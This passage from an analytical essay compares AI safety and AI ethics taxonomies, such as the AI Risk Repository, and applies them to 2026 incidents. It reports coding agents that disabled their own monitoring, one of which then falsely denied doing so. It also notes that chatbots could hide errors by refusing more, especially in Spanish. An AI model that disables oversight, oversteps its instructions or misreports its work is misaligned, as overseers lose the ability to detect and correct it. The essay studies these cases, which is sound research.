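The most telling cases are papers about harm caused by safety measures. Several found that toxicity filters, or training meant to make models less offensive, harmed speakers of African American English. The researchers described these harms as ethical problems, so the model classed the papers as ethics. A developer who looked only for work labelled "safety" could miss evidence that its own safeguards were hurting people.

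Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. They conclude that whether a harm counts as catastrophe or bias depends on who would be harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

The counts are compatible with this conclusion but do not establish it. Most safety abstracts name no group of people at all, so their omission of Black communities is part of a wider omission. Silva and Oduro could answer that this is Wynter's point, since people who speak of humanity in general may have one group in mind. But researchers on race might also choose ethics conferences because reviewers there know the subject, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from abstracts alone. It would help to check whether researchers call harms to some groups safety problems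 more often than similarly severe harms to others.

Their point about severity is stronger when cases support it. For example, an American healthcare model underestimated Black patients' needs, which could leave seriously ill people without care. Kroll and colleagues discuss this as a failure of safety engineering, while Silva and Oduro's rules would classify it as ethics. Whether a definition of safety should exclude such a case is a question about values, and counting papers can't settle it.

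The two teams also see different obstacles to cooperation. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They recommend joint conferences and shared benchmarks, such as one that tests a model for both fairness and resistance to jailbreaks. Silva and Oduro worry that others will use their findings to absorb research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. A shared benchmark could partly address that concern if it also measured how often a model's safeguards block harmless messages in African American English.

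## Attempts at a common classification, tested on incidents from 2026

Researchers who count safety papers under different definitions could compare their results more easily with a shared set of classes. The largest attempt at one is the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues built from other people's lists and which they review twice a year.

### Building the AI Risk Repository

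The team's searches, most of them in April 2024, produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened them with a program that learns from each decision to keep or reject a paper and shows the most promising remaining papers next. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were no longer finding relevant papers. The program had placed one of four papers that the team already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue, and the researchers had to switch to a different model to bring it to the top.

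The searches and experts' suggestions yielded 43 documents, and later recommendations added 31. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one industry or one kind of risk, so a safety standard for cars would not qualify.

They copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording where they could. A broad heading such as "Privacy risks" can count as one risk, and so can each subheading under it. A document that divides its subject finely therefore adds more to the totals than one that covers the same dangers under a few headings.

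The researchers classified the risks by trying an existing taxonomy on a sample, changing it wherever risks did not fit, and trying again. For causes, they began with Yampolskiy's table, which uses one set of headings for both who or what caused a danger and whether it was intentional. They split these into separate questions and kept his question about timing.

| Question | Answers, as shares of the coded risks |
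|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, people 38%, other 21% |
| Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

To classify hazards and harms, the team began with six areas of risk from language models that Weidinger and colleagues had published in 2022. Many risks involving faults and dangerous behaviour in AI systems fit none of these, so the team added a seventh domain.

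| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A system works worse for some groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | A model leaks personal data |
| Misinformation | 2 | A chatbot gives false information by accident |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | A criminal uses AI for fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | People rely on a system too much |
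| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competing developers release unsafe systems |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | A system pursues goals that conflict with people's |

The domains are not all defined on the same principle. Misinformation and misuse overlap, as they do in many lists, and competition between developers is a cause of harm rather than a type of harm. The coders put each risk only in the domain that seemed most relevant.

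One person coded each risk in the Repository and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would sort new risks the same way. They report high agreement between the two screeners, but only about which documents to include. When Jiao and colleagues tested their own classification of failures, the two coders agreed too little to support firm conclusions, even though both belonged to the team. Outside coders using the Repository might agree more often, because each of its questions about causes has only three possible answers, but this is untested.

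### What the gaps measure

The lists cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. More than three quarters include something on the safety of AI systems, but only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Two documents (3%) mention AI welfare, the question of whether people could wrong an AI system that turned out to be sentient.

These figures make the lists look more incomplete than they are. The team added classes until every codable risk fit into one, so the 24 subdomains cover roughly everything that anyone has listed, and nearly any single list will lack some of them. The average share covered also depends on how finely the team divided the subject. If they had split environmental harm into energy, water and mining, the average would probably have been lower for the same lists.

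A gap can also be deliberate, as when a list limited to harms to people, property and the environment leaves out AI welfare. The low figure for interactions between AI systems is more worrying, because these interactions can cause harms that the usual definitions cover, for example when every pharmacy's AI purchasing agent buys a scarce drug early. Slattery and colleagues expect this class of risk to matter more as AI systems deal with one another directly. But the Repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so readers cannot use it to decide which gap to fill first.

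### Research activities and layers

The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 classifies research activities instead of risks. It divides them into development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (measuring the systems' risks), and control (monitoring the systems and intervening once they are in use).

An AI system that pursues its own goals is one entry in the Repository, but addressing that risk takes work in all three of these areas. Researchers can try to train systems without such goals, test for the goals, and limit what a system can do if the tests miss them. One activity can also address many risks, since a good monitor might catch both a fraudster and a faulty program. The Singapore list would be more useful to a foundation deciding what research to fund, and the Repository to a company checking what could go wrong with its chatbot.

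*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, by Chen, Gong and colleagues, divides AI safety into three layers. The functional layer covers whether a system works as intended and withstands attacks. The ethical layer covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. The ecosystem layer covers disinformation, misuse, the origins of content, and alignment with human values.

The ecosystem layer makes sense because many companies now build on the same few models, so a fault in one model can spread to every company that uses it. But alignment fits oddly there. A model that deceives its developer is not working as intended, which would put it in the functional layer, and it could do so even if only one company used it.

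Chen and colleagues also compare their survey with eleven others and find that only theirs covers all three layers. This is a weak test of completeness because they chose the layers. For instance, they mark the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as lacking the ethical layer, but that report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### Three incidents under six schemes

Classifications that look tidy on paper may still disagree about real events. Three incidents from the autumn of 2026 show where.

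In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One suppressed alerts to the security team during a repair, and the other removed a monitoring component while moving a program, then told the user it had not done so.

On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that another Waymo car had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days later.

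Before the American midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI services on voters' questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The figures are from Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

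| Scheme | Agents that weakened monitoring | Cars in a construction closure | Wrong voting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Non-malicious development fault | Non-malicious development fault | Non-malicious fault, from development or use |
| Leike and colleagues | Probably specification | Robustness | Specification or robustness |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake | Mistake, or misalignment if the model knew better |
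| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Jiao and colleagues | Model behaviour or deployment | Model behaviour or deployment | Model behaviour or deployment |
| Developers' frontier safety frameworks | Related to loss of control | No common category | No common category |

The classifications by Avižienis and colleagues and by Bengio and colleagues each put the three incidents in much the same class. Their labels usefully rule out an attacker but give an engineer little idea of what to repair. The frontier safety frameworks sort by the size of a possible catastrophe, so they separate the agents from the other two incidents, even though the agents may have done no damage and a wrong polling date could already have kept somebody from voting.

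### Were the agents mistaken or misaligned?

Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. In the alerts case, the agent relied on an earlier instruction not to send messages, given for a different purpose. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

DeepMind's scheme separates misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knew. The agents evidently knew they were weakening a safeguard, but it is less clear whether they knew OpenAI would object. They resemble a contractor who is told to keep quiet during a meeting and disconnects the fire alarm, misunderstanding the instruction but knowing what the alarm is for.

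The agents seem to meet DeepMind's broad idea of knowledge, because an agent that asks itself whether to preserve a safeguard can probably predict why removing it is harmful. The false denial is stronger evidence of knowledge. If the agent still had a record of removing the monitor, it could have known its answer was false. It might instead have lost track of its work and written a careless summary. The record should help to settle which explanation is right, and so might a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

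OpenAI has not determined whether its agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This question differs slightly from DeepMind's, because an overzealous agent could still be misaligned in DeepMind's sense if it knew that its developer would object and carried on to finish the task. Such an agent could also be called "benign", since that word describes its aim, whereas DeepMind's label depends on what it knew.

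An experiment could distinguish zeal from evasion. Researchers could give an agent many similar repairs in which the easiest solution is to remove a component. In half of them, the component would be a safety monitor. In the other half, it would be something equally important that does not monitor the agent, such as a backup system. An agent that removed monitors and backups equally often, say in 2% of cases, would seem careless about safeguards in general. If it removed 10% of the monitors but only 2% of the backups, evasion would be more likely. The main difficulty is that a capable agent might recognise the experiment and behave better than usual.

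Incident reports alone cannot settle the question, because people look for incidents selectively. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. But a company that studies misalignment will investigate a missing monitor more closely than a missing backup, so a pattern in its reports may partly reflect what the company was looking for.

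The label affects what OpenAI should do next. If the agents made a mistake, clearer instructions would help, such as a rule that nobody may change a monitor unless the task names it. If they were misaligned, that rule would stop them from changing monitors this way but leave the underlying tendency in place. Developers would then need to change the training and check for similar behaviour in tasks unrelated to monitoring.

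OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable. This remedy works under either label, because an agent that cannot reach its monitor cannot disable it, whether through a misunderstanding or deliberately. OpenAI can therefore make the change before it knows which label fits, but it still needs to know before deciding how far to trust the same model with other work.

### The car that passes most tests

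The cars are easier to classify. Leike and colleagues would probably call this a robustness problem, since Waymo wants its cars to stay out of closed lanes and they failed to do so in unusual conditions. That label suggests training and testing the cars on more closures.

After similar incidents in May, Waymo had already paused freeway rides and made changes to correct the problem. It began to bring the rides back in late July, but according to the regulator, its cars continued to enter construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, after cars drove past signs marking closed ramps. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over problems with closed freeway lanes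 and police hand signals.

Given this history, "model behaviour" seems incomplete as a label. The fault in May may have been in the software, but by November someone had also judged that the correction was good enough. An engineer using STPA would treat the decision to resume freeway rides as a control action and ask what evidence the managers had, including whether they had tested the cars on closures like those in May or on a wider range. This is unclear from the published reports, so "deployment" is only a possible label for the second failure.

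California narrowed the conditions in which the cars may operate, a remedy that did not depend on the answer. It will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The cars could still drive on city streets. An operational design domain is supposed to work this way, although here a regulator had to impose the limit.

Waymo replied that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. They also don't address the regulator's concern, because an average over all roads can be excellent while one situation remains dangerous. Road workers face much more of the danger in that situation than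 the average person does. Similarly, a pharmacy chatbot can be accurate overall and wrong about children.

### Wrong answers about voting

The schemes disagree about the wrong voting answers because those answers may have several causes. A model that learned an old deadline and never received the new one has a robustness problem, since the world changed after its training. A model whose training rewarded confident answers has a specification problem. If a model had information that the deadline was wrong and gave that deadline anyway, Shah and colleagues would call the model misaligned. A developer would respond to the first case with fresher sources, to the second with a different reward, and to the third by checking what information the model had.

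The differences between services suggest that much depends on the product. Claude was wrong or out of date in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

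If Anthropic is right, the model could be unreliable in the test but safer in the product voters use. This would support Dobbe's view that safety is a property of the whole system. But Anthropic's safeguards would not help voters who use another company's product built through the developer interface, unless that company adds its own. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards made little difference, and any fix has to start with the model or its sources.

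The test also doesn't show how much harm occurred, because it counted answers rather than the voters who believed them. Many people may have checked with an election office before they acted, so nobody can estimate lost votes from an error rate alone.

Classifying the incident as "misinformation" would hide a difference between languages. For the same voting questions, 32% of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. The Repository has a subdomain for unequal performance across groups, but a coder who must choose the single most relevant class would probably put the incident under false information. A developer could then reduce false answers by making the chatbot refuse more often, which would make the incident seem under control but might leave Spanish speakers with even less help.

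### What ends up in "Other"

The Repository's questions about causes are easy to answer for the cars and for most of the voting errors. AI caused the risk, unintentionally, after deployment. The questions are harder to answer for the agents, which expected their actions to weaken monitoring. That seems to make the result "intentional" under the Repository's definition, even if the agents meant no harm. The agents were also acting on people's instructions, which they misread. If the instructions and the misreading together caused the risk, the entity is "Other".

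Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied such leftover categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about how classifications shape the work of the people who use them. One of their main cases is the International Classification of Diseases, which health services use to record causes of death. A doctor who is unsure why a patient died can choose a residual category, which keeps invented causes out of the statistics. But a doctor in a hurry can choose the same category to avoid thinking about the cause, and the finished tables do not show why it was chosen.

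Bowker and Star also treat leftovers as evidence about a classification's design, because they show what its makers found hard to place. The Repository's "Other" class contains two different kinds of risk. Some are there because the original document did not say who or what caused them. Others are there because people and AI caused them together, as when an operator trusts a car's software too much. This second kind may be well understood, and is left over only because the classification is designed for risks with a single cause.

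"Other" is also ambiguous for timing, because it includes risks with no stated time and risks that arise both before and after deployment. The 21% and 25% therefore can't be used to measure how much is unknown. Slattery and colleagues recognise that many risks come from interactions between people and AI, and say that their taxonomy simplifies this. Separate classes for "both" and "not stated" would be a small change that preserves the distinction.

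Between about 24% and 70% of the coded risks in the Repository have a definite answer to all three causal questions, and the rest have an incomplete causal label. The share would be about 24% if no risk were "Other" more than once, and 70% if the same risks were "Other" every time. A further 136 risks are outside the causal classification because their descriptions contained too little information. "Other" was also available for unstated causes, so another team might have excluded more or fewer risks.

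*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* handles uncertainty differently, by having annotators mark each cause they choose as "known" or "potential". In one case, Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. The system's purpose was obvious from news reports, but experts had to infer technical causes such as limited training data. Roughly half the labels the team had assigned were only "potential".

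Under this method, the incident with OpenAI's agents could have two labels, "misalignment, potential" and "mistake, potential". A researcher looking for every possible case of misalignment would find it, and one looking only for confirmed cases could exclude it. This seems better than forcing a choice between the two or filing the incident under "Other". The drawback is that a label can stay in a database for years after people have forgotten that it was uncertain, especially if someone turns the entries into a chart.

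### Four ways of handling the safety and ethics divide

A common classification would not by itself make people cooperate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* describes four ways the two sides deal with their disagreements.

| Way | What people do | Possible benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Brings out hidden assumptions | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
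| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement and get on with technical work | Less friction in the short term | Each side keeps a caricature of the other |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences but pursue separate agendas | Both sides stay visible | Problems that belong to both get lost, and people reinvent each other's ideas |
| Critical bridging | State their differences openly and work together on selected problems | Shared tests, standards and proposals | May not be feasible or desirable everywhere |

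Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging. They recommend that the two sides start with problems both already study, and do not expect the sides to merge or to agree about values. The two sides could, for example, hold a debate with agreed rules, jointly look for a model's weaknesses, or design a test together.

The voting answers are a good candidate for a joint test. Safety researchers would want fewer false answers, and ethics researchers would want Spanish speakers to get as much help as English speakers. If each group ran its own test, a chatbot that refused most questions in Spanish might do well on the safety test and badly on the ethics test. A joint test could score correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately in each language. Both groups could use it without changing their views on extinction or justice.

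However, the definitions somewhat bias the comparison between the four ways. Critical bridging requires good faith by definition, while radical confrontation means trying to discredit opponents. The paper also distinguishes the four ways partly by whether they lead to constructive integration. A joint workshop that ended in hostility would presumably no longer count as bridging, so bridging's record is unlikely to look bad.

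The other approaches also have advantages. An engineer who teaches Waymo's cars to recognise traffic cones can reasonably ignore the dispute. Separate agendas can protect a small field's methods and budget. Confrontation has produced some of the best criticism in the field, including Raji and Dobbe's comparison of *Concrete Problems* with real accidents, though that paper disputes the list, not its authors' motives. The main weakness of coexistence is that nobody may take responsibility for a problem such as the refusals in Spanish. Two separate teams could avoid this by agreeing which of them will test for it.

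Bridging also requires the two sides to share a problem, which they may not do even when they use the same word. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields are concerned with transparency. For a rejected job applicant, transparency means an explanation she can challenge, while for someone investigating OpenAI's agents, it means a way to find out what a model knew when it denied removing the monitor. A tool that reads a model's internal activity might help the investigator but be useless to the applicant. Researchers on a joint transparency project would need to notice this difference early, or they would end up working on two separate problems.

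Some disagreements will remain even when both sides are working on the same problem. *Bridging the Gap* describes the divide as a struggle over scarce resources such as funding and public attention. A joint voting test avoids that struggle because one set of questions serves both sides. But if a foundation can afford only a study of Spanish-speaking voters or an experiment on agents that evade monitoring, one side will lose the grant, and being well understood by the other side may not matter to them.
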